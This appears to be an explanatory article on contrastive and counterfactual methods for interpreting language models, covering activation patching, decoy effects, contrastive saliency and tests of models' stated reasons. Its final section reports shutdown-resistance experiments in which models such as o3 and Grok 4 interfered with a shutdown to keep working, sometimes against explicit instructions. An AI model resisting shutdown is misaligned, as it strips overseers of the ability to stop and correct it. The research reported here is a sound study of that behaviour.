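Style is often the operative consideration by the first measure but seldom by the second. As with Ana's bicycle, a small matter can decide a direct comparison when little else separates the options. The judges were open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, so the percentages may not hold for newer systems, but the reason for the gap does not depend on the model.

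### What stays fixed

Suppose an instruction makes the purchasing system give safety double weight. Alder now scores 23, and buying nothing still scores 15. Deleting price lowers Alder's score to 18 and deleting speed lowers it to 17, so neither deletion reverses the choice, but deleting safety does. Price is therefore no longer operative against buying nothing, though Alder's price has not changed.

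Testers usually hold a prompt's instructions fixed and then report the result as if it did not depend on them. One remedy is to vary the instructions. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) describes 140,000 trials in which models chose between a standard and a premium version of a product, such as a chef's knife. The prompt also included a cue that the purchase was for pleasure or for practical use. The researchers varied the premium version's price and measured the log-odds of choosing premium over standard. They mainly looked at how much the models' sensitivity to price or quality changed between the two kinds of cue. An additive system with fixed weights would show no such change.

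The other considerations can also be strong enough to hide the effect of the one under test. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports an experiment in which shopping agents chose among three products. For OpenAI's o3, having the highest rating raised a product's chance of selection by 98 percentage points, while being favoured by a persuasive message raised it by only 4.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers note that the very large effect of ratings diminished the effects of the other attributes. The null result for the message is therefore weak evidence about its effect among products with equal ratings.

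Irrelevant features have more influence when the options are nearly equal. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) presented each pair of options in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. When one option was better in every respect, this happened in none of 1,260 comparisons. When each option was better in some respect, it happened 14% of the time, and when the two were designed to be equally good, 42%. A system that chose at random between equal options would pick the same position half the time, so the 42% shows an effect of position only to the extent that the models' answers are stable from run to run. Still, whether a test detects an effect of position would depend on which options it compares.

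### Activation patching

Researchers face the same four choices when they alter a model's internal state instead of its prompt. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and an MLP (a small feed-forward network), which transforms the information held at each word. In activation patching, researchers replace some of the activations these components produce in one run with those from another run, to find out which components matter for an answer.

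Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual method as three runs of the model:

1. Run the clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations.
2. Run a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activations with those saved from the clean run.

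If the patched run produces "Paris" and the corrupted run does not, the component matters for the answer. Researchers often express the result as the fraction of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs that the patch restores. Suppose the log-odds of "Paris" against "Rome" are 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run. The patch has restored half of the difference, so its effect is 0.5.

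The corrupted prompt supplies both the reference value, the Colosseum, and the foil, "Rome". A component that only detects that the sentence is about a landmark would have the same activation in both runs, so patching it would have no effect, even if the model needed it to answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this by replacing the same sentence in several ways. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre traces the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Replacing the whole sentence with its Italian translation traces the parts that deal with language. They also list ways to corrupt a prompt in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, where the correct continuation is "Mary".

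| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching then traces |
|---|---|
| John and Alice go; John gives | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| John and Mary go; Mary gives | The recipient's name and its position in the sentence |
| Mary and John go; Mary gives | The recipient's name, but not its position, which is unchanged |
| John and Mary go; Alice gives | Features particular to the task, such as the repetition of a name |

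The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the answer depends on it. If either of two components is enough, as with the two separate instructions to favour Alder, corrupting one at a time changes nothing because the other still produces the answer, but restoring either one to a corrupted run brings the answer back. If both are necessary, corrupting either one loses the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe "backup" heads that become active when researchers disable another head. In one study, these made up for about 70% of the loss, so the original head looked less important than it was.

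Zhang and Nanda measured how much these choices affected published findings about GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Earlier researchers had corrupted the subject of a factual sentence by adding random noise to the numbers that represent it, and concluded that the model's factual recall was concentrated in MLPs in its early-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but it largely disappeared when they replaced the subject with another landmark or name. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they patched together.

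In the task about who received the milk, noise and name replacement also identified different attention heads. Noise made one head in the first layer appear to harm performance, though earlier work had shown that this head helps by signalling that a name has occurred before. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces, and they offer tentative evidence. In some arithmetic tasks, replacing names or numbers gave a sharper result than noise did, so neither method always exaggerates.

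The choice of measure also affected the results. With name replacement, measuring the log-odds of the right name against the wrong one detected both of the "negative" heads known to push against the right answer, but measuring the right name's probability detected only one. Zhang and Nanda note that probability can overlook components of this kind. The right answer is already improbable in the corrupted run, so its probability has little room to fall. For example, a drop in log-odds from −5 to −6 lowers a probability only from about 0.7% to 0.2%. They recommend replacing words with similar words and measuring log-odds.

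Later work has treated the corrupted prompt as part of the definition of the task. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate behaviour inside models, pairs each input with a fixed counterfactual so that every method is tested on the same contrast. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses two counterfactuals for multiple-choice questions, one that changes which letter is correct and one that changes which content is correct, so the researchers can study how a model chooses an answer separately from how it finds the letter for it.

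Researchers have also changed the contrast to see whether the results changed. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes a method that compares two sets of prompts to find the components behind a behaviour. To study sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the researchers gave multiple-choice questions to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, as the target prompts. When they replaced the matched contrast prompts with general text from Wikipedia or the web, the method found nothing that influenced the behaviour, because the contrast text also differed from the target prompts in format and so no longer isolated sycophancy. Two random reshuffles of the matched prompts gave almost the same result as each other, so the result depended little on which sample of the same contrast was used. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), other researchers found that even rewording the template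 for the task about the recipient led to systematically different sets of components.

Patching also shows a limit of the additive example. In the purchasing system, safety's contribution to Alder's total is exactly what Alder loses when we delete safety. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested whether something similar holds for reward models, which give each answer a single score that developers use to train other models. The final score is a sum of contributions from the model's components, so we can calculate each one exactly. But across about 695 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the components' ranking by contribution did not predict their ranking by patching effect. The average rank correlation was −0.26 for one reward model and −0.03 for the other, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Changing one component changes what later components do, and other components may compensate.

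### When an added option changes the preference between two others

The purchasing system is also too simple in how it treats the menu. Adding the option to buy nothing lowers Alder's probability from about 94% to 83%, but the odds of choosing Alder over Birch stay at about 20 to 1. This property, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), holds whenever each option has a score that doesn't depend on the menu and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Under IIA, the choice of menu determines which contrasts we examine but not their values.

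People often violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and marketing researchers have known how to make them do so since the early 1980s. In a typical experiment, one product is better in one respect and a rival is better in another. The researchers add a decoy that is worse than the first product in every respect but worse than the rival in only some. More people then choose the first product. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) applied this design to language models, and *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) used it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acting as recruiters.

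In one of Valkanova and Yordanov's hiring prompts, candidate A has three years' experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, candidate B has six and three, and the decoy has two and five, which makes it worse than A on both counts. They repeated each question with the candidates in every order. In almost all of the six occupations they tried, the decoy made both models more likely to choose the candidate it resembled. The exception was GPT-4's choice of a mechanical engineer, where the effect appeared once they gave the decoy the same degree as the candidate it resembled. If each candidate had a fixed score, adding a decoy could only have lowered the probability of every other candidate. The decoy must therefore have changed how the models weighed the other candidates.

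An option can have such an effect even when the system almost never chooses it. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that reads a passage, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. They gave it tasks such as classifying messages from bank customers, first with only the correct label and the strongest wrong label, and then with a third label added. They wrote down their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made almost 300,000 calls.

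Every kind of added label shifted the log-odds between the original two. The typical shift, after allowing for random variation between calls, was between 0.20 and 0.52. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, produced a shift of 0.20 to 0.23. Shifts of this size would not have overturned Alder's lead of 3 over Birch, but they matter when the options are close. In the banking task, on items where both original labels had at least a 5% chance, adding one ordinary label changed the model's top choice about 15% of the time, and adding a paraphrase of the wrong label changed it 31% of the time. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since the model's answers vary.

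Adding an option can favour one of the existing ones. When the paraphrase was added, the correct label's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, because the paraphrase took its share mainly from the wrong label. The correct label's log-odds against the wrong one therefore rose by about 0.37. If the purchasing assistant behaved like Jev, listing Birch a second time under a slightly different name would improve Alder's odds against Birch. A tester who compared Alder with Birch before and after could mistake this for a change in how the assistant weighed price or speed.

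Rajput and colleagues also ran two smaller models for comparison. One scored each option separately, and its odds between the original labels barely moved. The other, a general language model called Qwen3.5-4B, read all the options in its prompt, and adding one label typically shifted its log-odds by 0.7 to 1.1. This is probably because changing the list of options also changes the text the model processes, as deleting Cedar from a prompt does.

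Other studies have found the same instability. Tripathi and colleagues showed Llama 3 judges two answers alongside a third, then swapped the third for another. The preference between the first two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, more often when the swapped answer came first in the list. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes models answering questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. Asked how important family is, a model might give "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7%, but 75% and 15% once the option "not at all important" is removed. In this illustration, removing an option the model almost never chose cuts the odds between those two answers from 12:1 to 5:1.

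Scoring each label separately can restore the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) but reduce accuracy. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each label, the scores barely changed as they added labels, but the highest-scoring label was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than when the model compared labels directly. Separate scoring also makes the system's choices easier to analyse by changing how it chooses, so a tester's result may not apply to an assistant that reads all the options at once.

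Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, examined how far two-option tests can replace a longer list. They used Laya, a small open model that works like Jev, and lengthened the list while keeping the question and the original options the same. Laya's log-odds for the correct option against a fixed rival rose by between 0.24 and 2.07 each time the number of options doubled. In Jev, by contrast, adding many labels from unrelated subjects eventually shifted the odds against the correct label, so longer lists do not always favour the better option. By combining the results of all the two-option contests, Khan and colleagues estimated Laya's accuracy on the full list to within 4.7 percentage points, but their estimates of the probability it assigned to the correct option were off by 9 to 23 points. The experiment used synthetic messages labelled by another language model, and only one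 family of models, so the figures may differ elsewhere.

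## Explaining a language model's answer against a named alternative

A saliency method scores each word of a prompt by how much it contributed to a model's output. Researchers developed most such methods for classifiers, which choose among a few labels, but a language model chooses each word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) argue that a single set of scores for such a choice mixes the evidence for many separate distinctions.

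Yin and Neubig give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". The next word should be a verb ending in "-ing", something that dogs do and something a person might want to stop. Methods that score how much each word of the prompt contributed to "barking" usually attribute most of it to the last word, "from". That word rules out "bark" and "barked", but "crying" and "walking" fit after it just as well. When Yin and Neubig scored "barking" against "crying", "dog" stood out, and when they scored it against "walking", "stop" did.

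### Scoring a word against a foil

Yin and Neubig adapted three existing methods. In the table, q(t) is the model's output score for the word it predicted, and q(f) is its score for the foil. The embedding x(i) is the list of numbers that represents prompt word i inside the model. The gradient g(i) gives the rate at which q(t) changes with each of those numbers, and g\*(i) is the gradient of the difference q(t) − q(f).

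| Method | Plain score of word i | Contrastive score of word i |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Sum of the absolute values in g(i) | Sum of the absolute values in g\*(i) |
| Gradient times input | g(i) · x(i) | g\*(i) · x(i) |
| Erasure | q(t) − q(t without i) | [q(t) − q(t without i)] − [q(f) − q(f without i)] |

Erasure sets a word's embedding to zero and runs the model again, so it is a counterfactual test that compares the word with a blank. It needs a separate run for every word, which gradient methods avoid by approximating the result. Gradient norm shows how strongly a word affects the answer but not which option it makes more likely.

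If q is a logit, the contrastive erasure score is how much the log-odds of the predicted word against the foil fall when we remove word i. Suppose that removing each of three words from the prompt lowers the logits by the following invented amounts.

| Word removed | Fall in "barking" | Fall in "crying" | Fall in "walking" | Score against "crying" | Score against "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
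| from | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| stop | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Scored alone, "barking" owes most to "from". Scored against either foil, it owes nothing to "from", because that word supports all three options equally.

For erasure and for gradient times input, the contrastive score is the plain score for the predicted word minus the plain score for the foil. A contrastive explanation therefore adds no information to the two plain explanations, but it removes what the two words share. Scores against different foils can also be combined. Subtracting the score against "walking" from the score against "crying" gives the score for "walking" against "crying", which for "dog" is 1.5. Gradient norm scores can't be subtracted in this way because gradient norm adds up absolute values.

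### How much the foil helped

Yin and Neubig checked the scores against known answers using BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. For example, "Many teenagers were helping themselves" is correct and "Many teenagers were helping herself" is not, and the deciding word is "teenagers". They wrote rules to find the deciding word, then recorded how high each method ranked it in GPT-2 and in GPT-Neo, a similar open model. Their mean reciprocal rank is an average over sentence pairs, in which a deciding word counts as 1 if ranked first and a half if ranked second. The table gives some of their results for gradient times input in GPT-2, with random scores for comparison.

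| Choice the model faces | Average distance to the deciding word | Plain | Contrastive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "themselves" rather than "herself" | 2.9 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| "often" rather than "ever" | 3.2 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| "doesn't" rather than "don't" after "a sketch of lights" | 3.9 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Singular rather than plural noun after "this" or "that" | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
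| "hasn't" rather than "haven't" after a singular name | 1.1 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

Naming the foil raised the rank of the deciding word in seven of the eleven kinds of sentence pair in these results and lowered it in four. In those four, the deciding word came immediately or almost immediately before the answer. Scores computed without a foil favour the preceding word anyway, so they were probably right in those cases by luck.

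The benefit also depended on the method and the model. Contrastive erasure beat plain erasure on nine of the eleven kinds of pair in both models, but contrastive gradient times input beat the plain version on only three of the eleven in GPT-Neo. Yin and Neubig conclude that contrastive scores match the grammar better overall. That is true of the averages, but someone using a single method on a single model could find the reverse.

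They also tested whether the scores help people predict a model's choices. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a prompt and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. In half the cases GPT-2 had preferred the wrong word, so knowing the right answer did not help. Across 4,000 guesses, the students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Explanations rated useful |
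|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, plain | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, plain | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Naming the foil made the students' guesses about 1.5 percentage points more accurate (p = 0.05). When GPT-2 had made a mistake, which is when an explanation is most needed, they did little better than chance. For erasure, the share of explanations rated useful rose by 18 percentage points, far more than the students' accuracy did.

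In their last experiment, Yin and Neubig compared frequent words with 10,000 foils each and grouped the foils whose contrastive scores picked out similar prompt words. When the predicted word was "he", one group contained "she", "her" and "herself". When it was "black", one group held other colours and another held nationalities and places, such as "Asian", "English" and "Italian". Thousands of possible foils may amount to a much smaller number of distinct questions.

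### The same idea in classifiers

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, had earlier worked out how to isolate a contrast inside a classifier. A classifier turns a text into a vector h, and its last layer computes each label's logit as the dot product of h with that label's weight vector. Let u be the fact's weight vector minus the foil's. The log-odds of the fact against the foil are then u · h. Any part of h at right angles to u adds the same amount to both logits, so it cannot affect the choice between them. The researchers remove it by replacing h with its projection onto u,

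h′ = u (u · h) / (u · u).

Since u · h′ = u · h, the projection preserves the log-odds between fact and foil and discards everything else.

To find out whether a feature matters to the contrast, they remove the feature and measure the change in the fact's share of the probability that the fact and the foil hold between them. If p is the probability before the change and p′ the probability after it, the effect is

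p(fact) / [p(fact) + p(foil)] − p′(fact) / [p′(fact) + p′(foil)].

They applied this to a model that predicts people's professions from short biographies. About 9% of the paralegals in the data are men, compared with 62% of the attorneys. When the model had predicted "paralegal", masking names and pronouns lowered that label's share against "attorney" by 10.5 percentage points on average. The share fell by 1.2 points against "accountant" and by 0.02 against "composer". The influence of names and pronouns on the model's choice of "paralegal" therefore depends on the alternative profession, and a test against "composer" would have missed the bias almost entirely.

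Another model judged whether one sentence follows from a second, contradicts it or does neither. Such models tend to answer "follows" when all the words of the first sentence appear in the second. Removing the information about shared words lowered the share of "follows" by 0.433 when compared with "neither", but by only 0.006 when compared with "contradicts". The removal technique deletes only information that a linear classifier could extract from the model's last layer, so the model may have used a feature in earlier layers even if removing it has little effect.

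### Where the foil makes little difference

Before Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) published *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, little direct evidence supported the claim that people explain contrastively by default. The researchers asked annotators to mark the words in 100 short biographies that explained the person's occupation. Some explained why the person was, say, a surgeon, and others why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician.

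Annotators given a foil marked four words on average, compared with eight for those without one. In the case of one surgeon, annotators with a foil no longer marked the phrase "medical degree". But the two groups agreed with each other about as much as annotators agreed within each group, so the foil seems to have made people more selective without changing the kind of word they chose.

Eberle and colleagues compared plain and contrastive scores across three families of language model they trained as classifiers. In two-label sentiment tasks, the two scores for a RoBERTa model were almost identical, with a correlation above 0.99. The table gives the rank correlations for tasks with more than two labels, where 1 means that both scores rank the words in the same order. Each range covers three sizes of model.

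| Task | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five medical occupations | 0.88–0.93 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.38–0.62 |
| Eight classes of animal | 0.97–0.99 | 0.70–0.86 | 0.54–0.79 |

The result for two labels follows from how classifiers usually learn. Training adjusts each label's logit in proportion to p(j) − y(j), where p(j) is the label's probability and y(j) is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. With two labels, these adjustments are equal and opposite. If both sets of weights start near zero, the two logits stay close to mirror images of each other, z(A) ≈ −z(B), and so

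z(A) − z(B) ≈ 2z(A).

The contrastive explanation is then the plain one multiplied by two. With n labels whose logits add up to about zero, the same reasoning gives

z(A) ≈ (1/n) Σ [z(A) − z(j)],

so the plain logit is already an average of the contrasts with every label. A named foil changes the explanation only if the contrast with that foil differs from the average.

T5 fits this pattern because it writes its label as text, and so chooses from its whole vocabulary rather than from five or eight labels. Its plain scores can include evidence merely that the answer is a noun or an occupation. But GPT-2 had lower correlations than RoBERTa despite having the same kind of output layer, so the number of possible outputs cannot be the only factor.

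### When to name a foil

In these formulas, a word's contrastive score is its plain score minus the support it gives the foil. If nothing in the text supports the foil, naming it leaves the explanation the same. In a dentist's biography, hardly anything suggests "composer", so the explanation of "dentist rather than composer" is nearly the same as the explanation of "dentist". For "dentist rather than surgeon", the words about medical training support both answers, so their scores cancel and the words about teeth remain.

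This also fits Eberle and colleagues' finding that plain and contrastive explanations were more alike when the model was more certain of its label. The correlation between certainty and similarity was 0.6 to 0.73 for RoBERTa. A model is uncertain when the text supports two labels, and the contrastive explanation then has support for the foil to subtract.

A researcher can get a contrastive explanation without naming a foil by explaining the model's probability for an answer instead of its logit. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) confirmed this for image classifiers, where explanations that started from the softmax output showed why a picture belonged to one class rather than the others. The foil in such an explanation is the mixture of rivals that affect the probability. If one rival holds nearly all the remaining probability, the mixture is effectively that rival,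 and naming it adds nothing.

A named foil is therefore most useful when several alternatives have substantial probability and different evidence separates the chosen option from each, or when the questioner cares about an option to which the model gave a low probability. Open-ended text generation usually meets the first condition, since grammar, meaning and style all affect the choice of the next word. A yes-or-no question usually doesn't, unless a third response, such as a refusal, also has substantial probability.

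### From short prompts to real failures

These three studies used mostly short texts and models that are now several generations old. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same difference between two logits to analyze mistakes that small open models made on four standard benchmarks. The benchmarks covered instruction following, mathematics, programming and AI agent tasks, and the inputs for the agent tasks averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

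The researchers looked for a fact (the wrong token) and a foil (an alternative to it) in each failed answer. Four language models each proposed the earliest token at which the answer went wrong, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. The foil was the highest-ranked alternative token that led to a correct answer when substituted. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the foil's by more than 1, which means the model was more than about 2.7 times as likely to choose the wrong token as the foil. About 21% of the 926 failures met these conditions, ranging from 17% for the agent tasks to 41% for mathematics. The results therefore describe failures that could be traced to a single token.

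One prompt forbade commas, but Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote a comma where "and" would have led to a correct answer. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted heavily against the comma. It clearly did in a version with 4 billion parameters, but not in the smaller model. Giving relevant words too little weight was the most common pattern across all four benchmarks. In most failures outside mathematics, the word scores alone showed the problem. Many mathematical errors remained unexplained, such as a wrong digit in an estimate of 1.0175 to the power of 20.

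Tan and colleagues also tested the scores by masking the highest-scoring words. Masking about two words, on average, was enough to stop the model from assigning the wrong token a higher probability than the correct one.

Even with a named foil, an attribution score can mislead, because it depends on which words are allowed to receive credit. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier word can receive credit for "noir", most of it goes to "Le chien est", which the model has just written, but if only the prompt can receive credit, most goes to "black". On 120 factual questions put to a small open model, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the credit and the question only 25%. A reader could wrongly conclude that the question hardly mattered.

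Nguyen recommends that researchers state five things: which score they are explaining, what they hold fixed, which output they are explaining, how the model generates it and which features can receive credit. A foil changes the first, because the score becomes a difference between logits instead of a single logit. It can also reduce the confusion in the French example. "Le chien est" fits "blanc" as well as "noir", so a score for "noir" rather than "blanc" should point back to "black". A score for "noir" rather than the feminine "noire" should point to "chien", which the model wrote.

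### When the model names the alternative

Sometimes the model supplies the foil. Suppose an assistant recommends Alder and adds that it ruled out Birch because Birch's profile gives no delivery time. The tester can add a delivery time to Birch's profile and ask again. Rastogi's experiment, mentioned earlier for its two conflicting measures, uses this idea. It was run on small models and reported in a single-author preprint from September 2026.

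Models seldom explain why they rejected a particular rival unless prompted. In a pilot, they named a rival and something it lacked in 20.8% of answers, and in 72.5% when the prompt asked them to. About 32% of the specific claims were false, because the profile contained what the model said was missing. The main experiment excluded these false claims, as well as cases in which the rejected candidate was the correct answer.

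In one item, Llama-3.1-8B was given profiles of six films and had to choose which of two films had the director who died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. Its stated reason for rejecting *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi took a sentence about a director's death from another film's profile, changed the names, and added it to the profile of *The Hole in the Wall*. The added sentence was false, but the model's stated objection was only that the information was missing. The model then chose *The Hole in the Wall*, which was not one of the two films in the question. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence, which described the film as a season of Chilean football, the model still chose *Nootrukku Nooru*.

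Each item had four edited versions, in a two-by-two design:

| Where the sentence goes | States the missing fact | Irrelevant, about the same length |
|---|---|---|
| Profile of the candidate the model said it rejected | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Profile of a candidate the model never mentioned, which also lacked the fact | Version 3 | Version 4 |

Comparing results within a row tests whether the sentence's content matters, and comparing them within a column tests whether its location does. The model always gave its most probable answer, and repeating the unedited question produced the same choice in all 1,264 items, so random variation cannot explain the changes.

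Rastogi ran the design three times. The first run gave Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B four candidates. The second used Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-14B and a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained from a Qwen model to reason step by step. The third gave the original three models six candidates.

Each odds ratio below is the number of items in which only one version moved the choice to the edited candidate, divided by the number in which only the other version did. In the first run, the earlier counts of 25 for the missing fact and 7 for the irrelevant sentence give a ratio of 3.57, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.54 to 8.26. The p-values are adjusted for the twelve comparisons, because making more comparisons raises the probability of a striking result by chance.

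| Comparison | Run 1: four candidates | Run 2: other models | Run 3: six candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, rejected candidate (1 v 2) | 3.57 (p = 0.021) | 1.67 (p = 1) | 2.13 (p = 0.15) |
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, unmentioned candidate (3 v 4) | 2.83 (p = 0.24) | 3.25 (p = 0.25) | 4.40 (p = 0.017) |
| Missing fact, rejected against unmentioned candidate (1 v 3) | 1.89 (p = 0.24) | 0.83 (p = 1) | 2.04 (p = 0.035) |
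| Irrelevant sentence, rejected against unmentioned candidate (2 v 4) | 2.11 (p = 0.35) | 1.22 (p = 1) | 4.00 (p = 0.0008) |

The 3.57 is the best evidence that a stated reason affected the choice, and it held up when any one of the three models was removed. But Rastogi designed the experiment to detect an effect in the comparison at the unmentioned candidate. If a model uses "gives the date of death" as a criterion, supplying the date should help any candidate that lacks it. In the first run the effect was in the expected direction, 17 items against 6, with a p-value of 0.035 before the correction and 0.24 after it. In the third run the comparison passed, but only because of Mistral-7B. Without that model, the uncorrected p-value was 0.30.

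The strongest result, mentioned earlier, has nothing to do with reasons. In the third run, an irrelevant sentence attracted the choice more often when it appeared in the rejected candidate's profile than in the unmentioned one's. The model did not see its earlier answer when it chose again, so it cannot have been defending or revising its rejection. This is probably because the candidate it names as rejected is its second choice. That candidate's initial probability was about twice the unmentioned one's in the first and third runs, so a smaller disturbance could tip the choice towards it. Rastogi checked the items where the two probabilities started close together, but there were too few to settle the question.

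Other features of the experimenter's sentences could also explain the effect. Relevant sentences came from the other profiles in the same item, so 28% of them mentioned another candidate, compared with 4.3% of the irrelevant ones. The effect on the rejected candidate grew when Rastogi dropped those cases, but it weakened to an odds ratio of 2.00 among the third of items in which the relevant and irrelevant sentences read about equally smoothly.

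Rastogi traced the error in the first extraction program to answers that named a choice and then explained a rejection. Llama's reply to the football sentence first named *Nootrukku Nooru* and then ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, but the program recorded *The Hole in the Wall* as the choice. Because the experiment was about rejections, it prompted the wording that the program misread. Another rule identified statements about parentage by searching for "son", so it also matched "person" and "Johnson".

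All six models have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and four of them come from the Qwen family. A further check with Phi-3.5-mini and Granite-3.0-8B supported the finding that content affects the probabilities, but did not clearly support an effect on the choices. Even the clearest result is about the second choice, which the model made from an edited prompt. As Rastogi says, it is still unknown whether the missing fact caused the original choice.

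### When the model also writes the change

In other tests, the model also decides what to change. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had models label a text, make a minimal edit to change that label, and then label the edited version. The models labelled the sentiment of film reviews and the logical relation between sentences. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes a variant in which the question stays fixed and the model rewrites its own explanation to support another answer, then answers again using the new explanation. The original explanation counts as faithful if the answer changes to the intended one.

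| Test | Foil | What changes | Who writes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rastogi | The candidate the model says it rejected | A fact appears in that candidate's profile | The experimenter |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | The opposite label | The text that the model labels | The model |
| *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* | Another answer to the same question | The model's explanation of its answer | The model |

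Kalyvas and colleagues used only two labels, so the foil was always the other label, and each model chose the reference value through its edit. Among ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, the share of edits that changed the label rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models also made a higher proportion of their edits to words that people had marked as evidence.

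When a prompt first made the model identify the key evidence, the model's edits were smaller and more of them fell on the words people had marked. But these edits changed the model's label less often, so the explanations that looked best to people were less accurate about the model.

Editing a model's explanation to argue for another answer may lead the model to give that answer. The switch shows that the model responds to explanations in its prompt, but not that the original explanation had anything to do with its first answer.

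When an edit written by the model fails, the model may have misidentified what its answer depends on, or it may just have written a poor edit. A success can also mislead because, unlike Rastogi's procedure, neither of these includes an irrelevant edit for comparison. An edit to a borderline review therefore counts as a successful explanation even if almost any rewording would have changed the label.

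## Experiments that try to separate self-preservation from other motives

An AI system that keeps working after someone tries to shut it down could have any of several motives. It may be trying to finish its task, protecting its survival as an end in itself, or following the wrong one of two conflicting instructions. The behaviour looks the same in each case, so researchers have changed the situation and checked whether the resistance disappears. As before, a system's "motive" here means a consideration its choice depended on.

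The first two explanations overlap, because an agent that wants to finish a task has a reason to stay on. Its survival is then an instrumental goal, pursued as a means to something else. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines an argument, made by Nick Bostrom among others, that agents with a wide range of goals will tend to preserve themselves, since most goals are easier to achieve if the agent keeps running. To find out whether a system resisted in order to survive or to finish the task, a tester needs a situation in which those two goals require different actions.

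### Palisade's shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, gave models a short list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown so that it could carry on. The published version, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models.

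According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task reduced Grok 4's rate only to 67%. Adding that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced it to 2%.

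Schlatter and colleagues were also surprised to find that models were less likely to obey the instruction not to interfere when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Even with this explicit instruction, one rate of interference they measured was 97%.

Each of these comparisons varies the strength or position of an instruction, and the reference value is a weaker instruction or none. The differences show that the instruction affects what the models do, but not which motive it had to overcome, because a clear order could override either a wish to finish the task or a wish to survive.

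### DeepMind's five conditions

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions. The team used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting a run as compliant only if the model's next action let the shutdown happen. A model that first looked around and then complied counted as a failure.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
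|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| The same, with shutdown given priority over all other instructions | 100% |
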